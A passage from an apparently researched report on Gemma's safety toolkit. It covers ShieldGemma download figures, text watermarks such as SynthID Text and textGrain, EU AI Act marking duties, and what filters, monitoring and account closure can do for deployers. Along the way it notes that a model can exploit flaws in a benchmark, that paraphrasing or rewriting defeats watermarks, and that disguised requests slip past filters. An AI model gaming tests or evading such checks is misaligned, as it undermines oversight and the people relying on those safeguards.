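| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. They kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model on this test, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier. But the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

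The effect may be small partly because Moonshot started late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came after K3's original training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the beginning. Another possible reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The scores are for the model as released, so they don't show how much of the reduction would remain if a user trained it further.

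### What Google discloses about filtering for Gemma

Google also filters Gemma's training data, as its team reports for Gemma 4, but it has been less specific about how this affects the model's dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues list the 2025 Gemma 3 technical report among several developers' documents that mention filtering for harmful content. None of these gave precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it checked the result. A deployer can't tell from such a description whether Gemma 3 lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge or has it and usually refuses to share it.

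## Who uses ShieldGemma and the rest of the toolkit?

People download ShieldGemma far less often than Gemma, and less often than some newer safety classifiers. Plenty of software can run ShieldGemma, but that doesn't show which products use it. Its low download counts also don't mean that most Gemma products run without a filter, because a deployer can put any company's classifier in front of Gemma.

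### Downloads of Gemma and ShieldGemma

Google reported more than 400 million Gemma downloads in early April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe announced a billion on 20 August, an increase of about 130 million a month. Google hasn't explained how it counts downloads. The technology news site TNW, in *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by model, year or platform, and quotes a Google engineer who said the total leaves out Gemma's integrations in Android and Chrome.

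The figures for ShieldGemma are much smaller. In April 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma Release*, the Hugging Face page that lists the text models, showed about 9,870 monthly downloads for the 2B model, 797 for the 9B and 133 for the 27B. The image classifier, ShieldGemma 2, had 3,346 in May. The 2B model had about 12 times as many downloads as the 9B, although it did far worse in outside tests.

Developers also get ShieldGemma from Ollama, a program for running open models on their own computers. Ollama's ShieldGemma page showed a total of 13,100 "pulls", or downloads, in February 2025 and 263,700 a year later, an average gain of about 21,000 a month. The total then grew by about 600,000 in roughly three months, reaching 864,400 in May 2026. By June it had risen by only another 16,000.

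A burst like that could come from a company installing the model on many machines, or from an automated test that fetches it again and again. The totals can't distinguish the two. Even at the height of the burst, ShieldGemma's downloads from Ollama and Hugging Face together came to less than 0.2% of Gemma's monthly average. (Google's total may cover more sites than these two, so the comparison is rough.)

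Ollama's 2B version of ShieldGemma stores its weights at about 4 bits each, which shrinks the file to 1.7 GB. It answers "Yes" or "No" at a temperature of 0, so the software always picks the likelier word. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5, at which the 2B model did badly in tests by Lek and colleagues. Ollama's examples don't return a score, so deployers who follow them can't set a different threshold.

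### What counts as a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site measures downloads by counting requests for particular files, usually a small settings file called `config.json`. A request for information about the file counts even if the software never fetches the model. A test program that checked the file 300 times a day would add 9,000 "downloads" a month, nearly as many as the 2B ShieldGemma gets.

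The count can also greatly understate use. If a company downloaded ShieldGemma once and ran it on its own servers to check a million customers' messages, Hugging Face would count one download. The site's figures also leave out copies people get elsewhere.

Some of those copies are on Hugging Face itself, where other users had published ten compressed versions of the 9B model by November 2024. One of them, DevQuasar's *shieldgemma-9b-GGUF*, had 37 downloads in a month. It offers the model at six levels of compression, and Hugging Face counts each file in this format as a separate download. Seven people downloading the whole set could therefore account for that figure, although most people take only one file.

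Lifetime download totals can also be unreliable. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, a user recorded the total for one popular Qwen model falling from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue. Monthly figures avoid this problem but can swing widely for a model with few downloads. Monthly downloads of the 9B ShieldGemma rose from 797 in April to 2,318 in September, according to a copy of Google's model page, and a single automated job could have caused the rise.

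Google may know more about these downloads than the public does. According to the same discussion, Hugging Face offers publishers daily download records and, on one of its paid plans, logs of individual requests. Such logs could help Google tell whether the downloads came from 9,000 people or one machine, but they wouldn't show what anyone did with the model afterwards.

Researchers who study open models also count derivatives, which are new models made from an existing one. *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses them alongside downloads. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from summer 2026 that counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. ShieldGemma 2 had 57 fine-tuned versions in May. Fine-tuning a model takes more work than downloading it, so 57 fine-tuned versions are better evidence of interest than 57 downloads.

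But a model derived from ShieldGemma isn't necessarily a safety filter. In May 2026 a developer published a further-trained version of the 2B model, which the hosting company Featherless lists as *ShieldGemma-2B-SFT-X9c* (2026) and describes as a model for general language understanding and generation. The developer started from another user's copy of ShieldGemma, so a count of models made directly from Google's original would miss this model.

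ShieldGemma is still more popular than most uploaded models. The 2B version gets more than 200 downloads in a day. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, reports that about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

### ShieldGemma beside other filters

It is fairer to compare ShieldGemma with other filters, since a product may need only one filter however many copies of Gemma its developers download. The table below includes the smallest Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, and both sizes of OpenAI's classifier, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* and *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* has the narrower job of looking for prompts that try to override a chatbot's instructions, and at 86 million parameters it is much smaller than the others.

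| Model | Checks | Month in 2026 | Monthly downloads on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | Text | April | 9,870 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Text | September | 2,318 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Text | April | 133 |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | Images | May | 3,346 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Text | June | 1,334,225 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Text | June | 59,013 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Text | August | 5,595 |
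| Prompt Guard 86M | Attempts to override instructions | September | 4,494,080 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard had 135 times as many downloads as the 2B ShieldGemma. Automated requests inflate these figures by an unknown amount, and one large user could account for much of the gap. The table is good evidence that ShieldGemma isn't the most downloaded open filter, but it can't show how many products use each filter.

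### Software that supports ShieldGemma, and products that use it

Deployers can run ShieldGemma in several ways. Kurniawan and colleagues wrote that every tool that supports Gemma 3, including Transformers, Keras and Ollama, also supports ShieldGemma 2. NVIDIA lists the 9B text model in its online catalogue, where programs can call it without the deployer installing it. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library has a *ShieldGemma* component that takes a text and returns a verdict.

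All this shows that engineers at these companies thought ShieldGemma worth supporting, but not that their customers chose it. The few catalogues with usage figures suggest little demand. On Replicate, a service that runs models for a fee, Google DeepMind's *shieldgemma-2-4b-it* had 55 runs in April 2025, about a month after its release. Runs are a better measure of use than downloads, but this figure covers only the first few weeks on one service. In May 2026, none of the companies that run models for Hugging Face's users offered ShieldGemma 2, and only one of the small apps that people publish on the site used it.

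India's government also lists the models in AIKosh, its national AI catalogue. By May 2026, the 9B model had 232 views there and *ShieldGemma-2b* had 74, both with no downloads. *ShieldGemma-2-4b-it* had 102 views and four downloads. The entries give a file size of zero, so the catalogue may only link to copies elsewhere. If so, the view counts are more useful than the download counts.

Named users are easier to find for Gemma than for ShieldGemma. Farabet and Lacombe mention NASA and two startups running Gemma in orbit, a health app from India's National Health Authority, and hospital triage at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences. They don't say which safety filters any of these use. Google DeepMind's product page for ShieldGemma describes what the classifiers do and lists their sizes, but doesn't name any customers.

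Several of these projects may have no use for ShieldGemma. A satellite that analyses images of the Earth won't receive hate speech. The Indian health app uses Gemma 4 to turn medical reports into a standard digital format, so a harassment filter would add little. The hospital system needs safeguards more, but its main danger is bad medical advice, which ShieldGemma's policies don't cover. Part of the gap between Gemma's downloads and ShieldGemma's may therefore come from uses where the filter would have nothing to catch.

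An outsider usually can't tell whether a product has a filter, because a chatbot's refusal may come from a classifier or from Gemma's own training. To estimate what share of Gemma deployers filter anything, a researcher would have to survey a representative sample of them or inspect their software, since even accurate download counts don't show how many deployers use a filter.

There is even less evidence about who uses the rest of the toolkit. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective API, directly cited lower demand as a reason for closing it. The archiving of LLM Comparator shows only that its developers stopped working on it, not that people stopped using it.

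### Why a deployer might choose something else

Cloudflare's price for Meta's Llama Guard 3 gives some idea of what it costs to run a second model. Cloudflare, which rents out computing power, charges $0.484 per million input tokens, according to its *llama-guard-3-8b*. Suppose a company has 10,000 exchanges to filter, each with a prompt and an answer, and each check takes 500 tokens. Llama Guard covers all its categories in one check, so the company would need 20,000 checks, which would cost about $5. ShieldGemma needs a separate check for each of its four policies, so the company would need 80,000 checks, which would cost about $19 at the same price.

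A cost of $19 would stop few companies from using a filter. But a deployer who chose an open model to keep messages on its own machines can't use a filter hosted by another company, and needs enough memory to run one itself. The 9B ShieldGemma has 9.24 billion parameters, which take up about 18.5 GB of memory at the usual two bytes each, on top of whatever the chatbot needs. Users noticed the workload early on. In December 2024, the two open discussions on Google's page for the 9B model were about checking all the policies at once and processing texts in batches.

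The download figures also fit this explanation. The 20B gpt-oss-safeguard has about ten times as many downloads as the 120B version, a gap similar to the one between the 2B and 9B versions of ShieldGemma. But small models are also easier to experiment with, so testing may explain part of the difference.

ShieldGemma's licence may discourage adoption, but the evidence for this is weak. Users must accept Google's own terms before downloading the model from Hugging Face. A company that chose Gemma 4 for its simple Apache 2.0 licence would therefore have to review a second set of terms to add Google's filter. OpenAI released its classifiers under Apache 2.0 (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). But Meta also restricts access to Prompt Guard, and that model had nearly 4.5 million downloads in a month.

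Google offers ShieldGemma's text models for English only, while Qwen lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard, so language must rule out ShieldGemma for some deployers. It is hard to say how much this contributes to Qwen3Guard's lead, because Qwen3Guard also comes in a smaller size and scored better in most outside tests.

Newer models may be drawing users away from Google's 2024 text classifiers. NVIDIA, for example, has offered a classifier, *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), since October 2025. But competition from the 2025 models can't explain ShieldGemma's slow start, because its total on Ollama was only 13,100 in February 2025, before Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard existed.

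Gemma 4's licence also doesn't require anyone to run a filter, and a deployer who skips one saves money and avoids blocking harmless messages by mistake. This could reduce the use of every open filter, but it can't explain why deployers who want one would pick Qwen3Guard over ShieldGemma.

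## Who uses the text watermark, and what does EU law ask of open models?

SynthID Text has better-known users than ShieldGemma. Google applies it to text from Gemini, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID Text for its hosted Claude models. Anthropic was responding to a European Union rule that requires companies offering AI systems in the EU to mark the text those systems generate. For an open model such as Gemma, the companies that build products with it must mark the text, and there is hardly any public evidence that they turn the watermark on.

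### From Gemini to Claude

The Decoder reported that Google was already watermarking text from the Gemini app and website when it released SynthID Text as open-source code in October 2024. The release allowed other companies to use the method.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's plan first appeared in a help article on 10 August 2026 and that the press covered it the next day. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) describes the debate the news started among Claude's users. On 14 August, Anthropic answered their questions in a longer post, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which identifies the method as a version of SynthID Text.

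Anthropic first promised to watermark text from future models and add older ones later. Its help article *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. Text from these models carries it in Anthropic's apps, its API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

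The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn the watermark off on models launched since 2 August. On six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or another sampling setting from its default. Even a host that controls the software can therefore have trouble adding a reliable watermark to models already in use.

### OpenAI uses a different method

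OpenAI had a text watermark for ChatGPT ready for nearly a year before deciding in 2024 not to release it. Almost 30% of users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. If only one company adds a watermark, it may lose customers to rivals that don't. A law that covers all of them reduces this risk, which probably helps explain why OpenAI changed course.

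OpenAI announced its new plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* on 5 October 2026, in response to the EU's AI Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the watermark is OpenAI's own textGrain, not SynthID Text.

Like SynthID Text, textGrain uses a secret key and the preceding text to influence the choice of each token. Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, gave the Chinese journalist 樊 a simplified example (*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 2026). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance.

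The method's new feature is a limit on how much randomness the watermark may remove, measured as a loss of entropy. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the watermark in the example removes 0.12 bits. OpenAI can set the limit so that the model can still give different answers to the same question. With 30 layers, SynthID Text can remove nearly all the randomness from such a choice.

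OpenAI says that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID Text, but it published no figures for the comparison at launch. OpenAI's own results show weaknesses that SynthID Text shares. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and 80% of 200-token ones, and did substantially worse on mathematics. In another test of 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter lowered it to 17%.

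The two companies also differ in where they apply their watermarks:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A version of SynthID Text | textGrain |
| Text from the company's own apps | Marked worldwide | Marked in the EU, for eligible users |
| Text from the API | Marked on all supported models | Marked only if the customer turns it on, for selected models |
| Who can use the text detector | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

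### What Google's public detector checks

Google also uses the name SynthID for its watermarks on images, audio and video, which work differently. The image version, for example, hides a signal in the pixels. OpenAI has used SynthID for images since May 2026 and for audio since July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It has not adopted SynthID for ChatGPT's text.

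On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to users worldwide. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports that the detector checks media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia models and can show which parts of an edited image carry the watermark. It handles more than a million requests a day across Google's services. Voss describes it as a tool for AI-generated media and gives images as the example, so the launch does not show that the public can now check text. The number of requests also does not show how much text carries a watermark.

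The detector could not recognise text from a Gemma chatbot anyway, because each deployer of SynthID Text chooses its own key. It could not recognise Claude's text either, because Anthropic has the key.

### Objections to Claude's watermark

Many users feared that the watermark would become a "scarlet letter" for anyone who used AI (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). Anthropic replies that a detection shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar, nearly all the words are still the user's, and there may be too few of Claude's for a detector to find the watermark.

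That should reassure people who use Claude to proofread more than those who use it to translate. Anthropic confirms that translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English gets a fully watermarked essay, even though the ideas and argument are their own. A teacher who took a detection result as proof of cheating would be wrong, and Anthropic can't control how teachers interpret it. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, a university commentary, welcomes the new transparency but also sees a risk in how people will respond to it.

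Users also asked whether the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in its internal tests. It also cites Google's live test on Gemini, and a controlled study in which people compared marked and unmarked answers and saw no difference in quality. To explain why, Anthropic compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are effectively random to the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise where they came from.

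The comparison works well for a single answer, but it leaves out the loss of variety when people ask the same question again. The software can prevent that loss only by keeping a record across answers.

Programmers worried that a changed word could break their code. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't act where only one token is right, so code contains less of it than prose does, mostly in places such as comments, where the wording can vary. The watermark adds no tokens to an answer, so it doesn't raise the price, and Anthropic describes its effect on speed as negligible.

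Anthropic's reply on privacy depends more on trust. The company states that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about the user, their organisation or their chats. However, the technique could be used to carry such information. The watermark that Jiang and colleagues built on tournament sampling can hide a 36-bit message, enough to give every person on Earth a different number. Anthropic doesn't need such a message to comply with the law, but outsiders without the key can't easily confirm that there isn't one.

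Companies that publish marketing text worried instead about search rankings. Within days of the announcement, people on LinkedIn and X were claiming that Google would no longer rank pages made with Claude. *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, rejects this and argues that Google has watermarked Gemini's text for two years and never used the watermark for ranking. An outside agency can't inspect Google's ranking system, so its claim about ranking is weak evidence. A better argument is that Google would need Anthropic's key or access to Anthropic's detector to find the watermark in Claude's text.

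Some users made the opposite complaint, that people can edit the watermark away. Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes it, and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is fair if a person rewrote every sentence by hand, but someone can also have a second language model rewrite the text, which is then still AI-generated but no longer carries Claude's watermark.

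### What EU law requires for text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

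The law doesn't prescribe a method. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drew up with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50, and national authorities will assess their measures individually. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission also published guidelines on the law's scope on 20 July.

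For text, signatories to the Code make these commitments:

- They put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text, such as a chatbot's answers. One layer of marking is enough, because plain text can't carry metadata. Text in a PDF or Word file normally needs signed metadata as well.
- They don't have to watermark text shorter than 200 tokens.
- They provide a detector free of charge. If a text detector is unreliable, they may restrict it for the time being to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers.
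- They measure the detector's errors on texts of different lengths and kinds, and test whether the watermark survives changes such as synonym swaps, paraphrasing and translation.
- By 2 February 2027 they make their detectors work with those of other companies. One way is a public signal in the content that tells people which detector to use.

A company may also keep a log of generated text and check suspicious passages against it, but a log alone isn't sufficient.

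The limit of 200 tokens is about 150 English words, so many chatbot answers need no watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues chose this limit because current methods reach only "a basic level of reliability" at that length, and they expect it to fall as methods improve. OpenAI's detection rate at that length was only 80%, even on a subject that suited its detector, which supports their choice.

The robustness tests are harder to pass with current technology, because they include paraphrasing and translation, which defeat SynthID Text and textGrain. The Code requires robustness only as far as technically feasible and lets companies withhold weak detectors from the public. Regulators will therefore have to decide how poorly a watermark can perform and still comply.

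Article 50 also covers people who use AI to publish text on matters of public interest. They must tell readers that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A hidden watermark doesn't replace this visible notice.

### Who has to mark text from Gemma

The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* explains that the AI Act calls those who build and distribute an AI system "providers" and those who use one "deployers". A pharmacy that builds a chatbot on Gemma deploys Gemma in the ordinary sense, but if it offers the chatbot to customers in the EU, the Act treats it as the provider of an AI system, and it has to mark the chatbot's text. The foundation, which supports open-source software projects, tells its contributors that Article 50 is the part most relevant to them, so it evidently doesn't think an open-source licence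 exempts them.

Google supplies the pharmacy with a model, but the duty in Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems. Under the Code, those providers keep the "primary responsibility" even if they rely on a watermark from the model's developer or another company. When Google hosts Gemma itself, as in Google AI Studio, it provides the system, so the duty applies to Google.

OpenAI's plan for its API follows the same division. The watermark stays off unless the customer turns it on, so that customers can decide how it fits their own obligations. But because OpenAI runs the model, it can add the watermark when a customer asks, while the pharmacy has to add it to its own software.

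The rule is about systems that companies place on the market, so it is hardly aimed at a private person who runs Gemma on a laptop to write letters. Even if the law applied to them, nobody could check whether they had used a watermark.

The first draft of the Code suggested encoding a mark in the weights of open models. Every copy of a future Gemma would then have carried the mark, even if the business using it never thought about watermarking, although known methods only partly survive further training. The final Code drops this suggestion and only encourages model developers to "implement watermarking at the model level" and make it easy to integrate. It defines "encouraged" as voluntary. The phrase "model level" is misleading, because the Code describes a watermark added while the model generates text. SynthID Text works this way, so Google had already done much of what the final Code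 encourages when it released the tool's source code in 2024.

The rule on metadata marks is also looser for open-source licences. Signatories normally have to forbid users to remove the marks, but if a system or model has a free and open-source licence, the documentation only has to say that users should leave them in place. This suits Gemma 4, whose Apache 2.0 licence has no rules about use, but it matters little for chatbot text, which can't carry metadata.

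Google has signed the Code, according to MacroPolo Archive and the newsletter God of Prompt. Signing as the provider of Gemini would not commit Google to marking text that other people generate with Gemma. Companies can also sign as model developers, as Anthropic has done in addition to signing for its systems. The commitments then apply to the model or its marking tools "as appropriate", which doesn't specify how they would apply to weights that anyone can download. Google could, for instance, offer a tested detector to companies that build on Gemma, which currently have to make their own.

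Turning on SynthID Text is easy for the pharmacy, but if it signs the Code, it also has to keep the key secret, build a detector, measure the detector's errors and give experts free access to it. If the pharmacy has fewer than a million monthly users and the detector is expensive to run, it may charge others for heavy use. The Code allows small companies simpler ways to comply and lets them rely on other companies' tests. A pharmacy that used Claude would instead get the watermark and the detector from Anthropic, though Anthropic warns such customers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them. The pharmacy could also avoid having to watermark plain text by limiting its chatbot's answers to under 200 tokens.

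### Do deployers of open models turn the watermark on?

Google and Anthropic, the known large users of SynthID Text, apply it on servers they control. Their use shows that the method works at a very large scale, but not that people who download models choose to use it.

Users of the open-source SynthID Text watermark are even harder to count than those of ShieldGemma. SynthID Text is a setting in the Transformers library and has no weights of its own, so Hugging Face can't report downloads for it. Outsiders also can't run the detector on a product's text without the product's key. A company could therefore have used the watermark since 2024 without anyone noticing, unless it said so.

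Judging by the incentives, few deployers have probably turned the watermark on. It is off by default, and the EU's rule didn't apply until August 2026. A deployer that turned it on had to manage a key and a detector and, if ChatGPT's users are any guide, risked annoying its customers. Companies with products in the EU now risk a fine if they break the rule. For products that were on the market before August, that risk began only on 2 December 2026, which is too recent for any effect to show. Deployers that don't offer their products in the EU have no such duty under EU law.

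Mistral, another developer of open models, introduced a text watermark called Keyrings and a detector for it in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. Keyrings uses several secret keys so that answers to the same question can still vary. Mistral reports that the detector catches 91% to 95% of marked text at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate OpenAI used. But Keyrings, like SynthID Text, acts on sampling, so a company that runs Mistral's open weights on its own servers has to add the watermark itself.

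## Can tools for deployers replace the safeguards of a hosted model?

A deployer who wants a safe product can use Google's tools to do part of what Google does for its hosted models, and can build most of the rest. The tools don't restrict someone who runs Gemma privately without them. How much that matters depends on what a given model could help that person do.

### The case for leaving safeguards to deployers

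Most organisations that build on Gemma have their own reasons to prevent harmful outputs. A pharmacy whose chatbot abuses customers will lose them, and a school whose AI tutor writes sexual content for a pupil will have to answer to the parents.

Deployers also know more than Google does about the people they serve. A school knows its pupils' ages, what they are studying and whom to call if one of them writes about suicide. It can also forbid things that a general chatbot has to allow. When no ready-made filter supports a deployer's policy, Google suggests an agile classifier, partly because it gives the deployer "complete control" over where and how the classifier runs.

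This is a better argument for giving deployers safety work than for open weights, because a customer of a hosted model can also add stricter filters. For the school, the advantage of running Gemma itself is privacy.

Since the first Gemma, Google has described a division of labour between itself and developers. Peran and colleagues told developers to consider "all the possible challenges at the application and model levels", and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* still takes that approach. When Nanda and colleagues introduced ShieldGemma, they wrote that deploying open models responsibly takes significant effort from developers and researchers. They also quoted Rebecca Weiss, executive director of MLCommons, as saying that the entire industry would need to invest in safety evaluators.

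Google's broader argument for Gemma 4 is that developers need autonomy and control, including the ability to run a model privately. Its examples are a project to automate state licensing in Ukraine and another that covers India's 22 official languages. A Ukrainian ministry is probably better placed than Google to write the rules for a licensing service, but it would need a filter other than ShieldGemma, which is English-only.

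Dividing the work can also fit what safety researchers recommend. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. In principle, different organisations can run different layers. If Gemma refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of the rest, 2% get through, whether the filter runs on Google's server or the school's.

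### What each safeguard requires

Google uses much more than one filter to protect its hosted models. Google (2026) describes safety filters outside the model and extra instructions given to it under certain conditions. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes account enforcement and "trusted access".

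The table compares these protections with the tools that Google has released.

| Safeguard | What a host does | Released tool | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Runs some filters that customers can't change and others with adjustable thresholds | ShieldGemma, agile classifiers | A threshold tested on the deployer's traffic, and policies for other harms |
| Monitoring | Uses software and reviewers to find patterns of misuse | None, though a deployer can log ShieldGemma's scores | Alerts, reviewers and any view of other deployers' traffic |
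| Account closure | Restricts or closes accounts | None | User accounts, and a way to stop a banned user from running Gemma elsewhere |
| Patching | Changes the model or filter for everyone at once | New model versions to download | A duty to install them |
| Withdrawal | Stops serving the model | None | A way to recall copies |
| Tracing output | Watermarks text with its own key | SynthID Text | A shared detector, and a watermark that users can't leave out |

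A capable deployer can fill many of these gaps for its own product. The pharmacy can keep records, hire a reviewer, switch its chatbot off and require customers to log in, but it can't do any of this for other copies of Gemma.

The first Gemma's terms required users to help with patching by making "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, disliked this clause because people who run their own model can avoid updates that break their carefully tested prompts. The April 2026 version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* says only that Google may update Gemma. Deployers who want to keep an old version for Willison's reason therefore have no contractual duty to replace it.

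The same terms let Google restrict, "remotely or otherwise", uses that break the rules, and if Google ends the agreement, the user must delete every copy. Google can't easily use these rights, because it would have to learn about the misuse first and can't reach a file on a disconnected laptop. These terms cover the models before Gemma 4. The Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4 has no such clause.

A host can also delay access. Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that starts with a small group of users can watch how they use the model before deciding whether to admit more. Once it publishes weights for anyone to download, it can't restrict access again.

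Whether these controls apply to Gemma depends on who runs it. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked about using Gemma 4 in his own programs through Google AI Studio. The reply was that his use fell under Google's API terms and its Prohibited Use Policy, because he was calling Google's servers and had not downloaded the weights. If he had run the model on his own computer, Google could not have cut off his access by closing an account.

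### A school that runs a Gemma tutor

Suppose a school runs Gemma 4 on its own server as a tutor for 600 pupils, who log in with school accounts. ShieldGemma can check their questions and the tutor's answers against its four policies. The school can also set a lower threshold for blocking than a service for adults would, as long as it checks that the filter doesn't block lessons on reproduction or terrorism.

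The school may be better than Google at following up a flag. A teacher who sees that a pupil has asked about self-harm can talk to the pupil that afternoon. But if each pupil sends ten messages a day and the filter wrongly flags 1.3% of harmless ones, as in the medical study described earlier, staff will have about 78 false alarms to read each day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 39 minutes, and the school needs to assign someone to do it.

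The school can also provide most of the other safeguards itself. It can suspend an account, install a new model during the holidays or turn the server off. It can use SynthID Text with its own key to check longer pieces of homework for the tutor's writing, though a match wouldn't prove cheating.

The tools give this school useful parts of a working system. A school without technical staff might still be safer with a hosted tutor, because the host would maintain the filters and fix newly discovered weaknesses. That school would have to weigh this benefit against sending pupils' conversations to another company.

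### A customer who misuses the pharmacy's chatbot

Suppose a customer uses the pharmacy's Gemma chatbot to write threats to a former partner. The pharmacy is honest, so it has put the safety tools in place, but the customer is working against them.

ShieldGemma's harassment policy covers threats, and the filter should block many of the requests. Monitoring can add a good deal because the pharmacy can count flags by account. The filter in the earlier example has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, an honest customer who sends 40 messages will get two wrong flags on average. A customer who asks for threats in 20 of 40 messages will get about 17 flags, 16 of them correct.

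If the pharmacy reviews every account with at least ten flags, the abusive customer will almost certainly be among them. Only about one honest customer in 50,000 would reach ten by chance. So a filter can identify a persistent abuser even when most of its flags are wrong, if someone keeps the logs.

The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but they may not be. A customer caring for a relative with an addiction might ask about overdoses every day and be wrongly flagged many times, so a person should read the conversation before closing the account. An abuser can also disguise the requests. If the filter then catches only 20% of them, the total falls to about five flags, too few to trigger a review.

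After the pharmacy closes the account, the customer can still register under another name, try another company's product or download Gemma. A host that serves several companies could notice similar requests from each of them, but the pharmacy sees only its own traffic. If the customer has found a trick that defeats the filter, the pharmacy also has to discover the trick and fix the filter without a host's help.

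Google's tools are a partial substitute here. They help the pharmacy keep its own product from doing the harm, but the same harm can still happen if the customer gives up on the chatbot and downloads Gemma.

### A person who runs Gemma alone

Someone who runs Gemma on their own phone to write threats is both the deployer and the user, so they have no reason to install ShieldGemma or turn on SynthID Text.

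A more accurate filter wouldn't stop harmful requests sent to copies of Gemma that run without one. If 200 of 1,000 harmful requests went to chatbots with filters and 800 went to private copies without them, a perfect filter would stop only 20%. Even if nearly all companies used ShieldGemma, most harmful requests could still come from the few people who avoid it.

The remaining obstacles to misuse are the model's refusals, which further training can undo, and any gaps in its dangerous knowledge. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that Gemini also needs monitoring because current training techniques are not robust enough to make models reject harmful queries reliably. If so, a private copy without monitoring is easier to misuse than the hosted model.

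A forum or messaging service can still run ShieldGemma on incoming posts, whoever wrote them and whatever model they used. This can help protect people from harassment and hate speech, which must reach someone to do their harm. It can't prevent harm that comes from what a model's user learns, such as how to build a weapon, because the user doesn't need to send the instructions to anyone.

### ShieldGemma's policies and Google's list of severe risks

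Google handles the worst of these dangers under a separate set of rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which describes how the company assesses its most capable models and decides whether to release them. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July.

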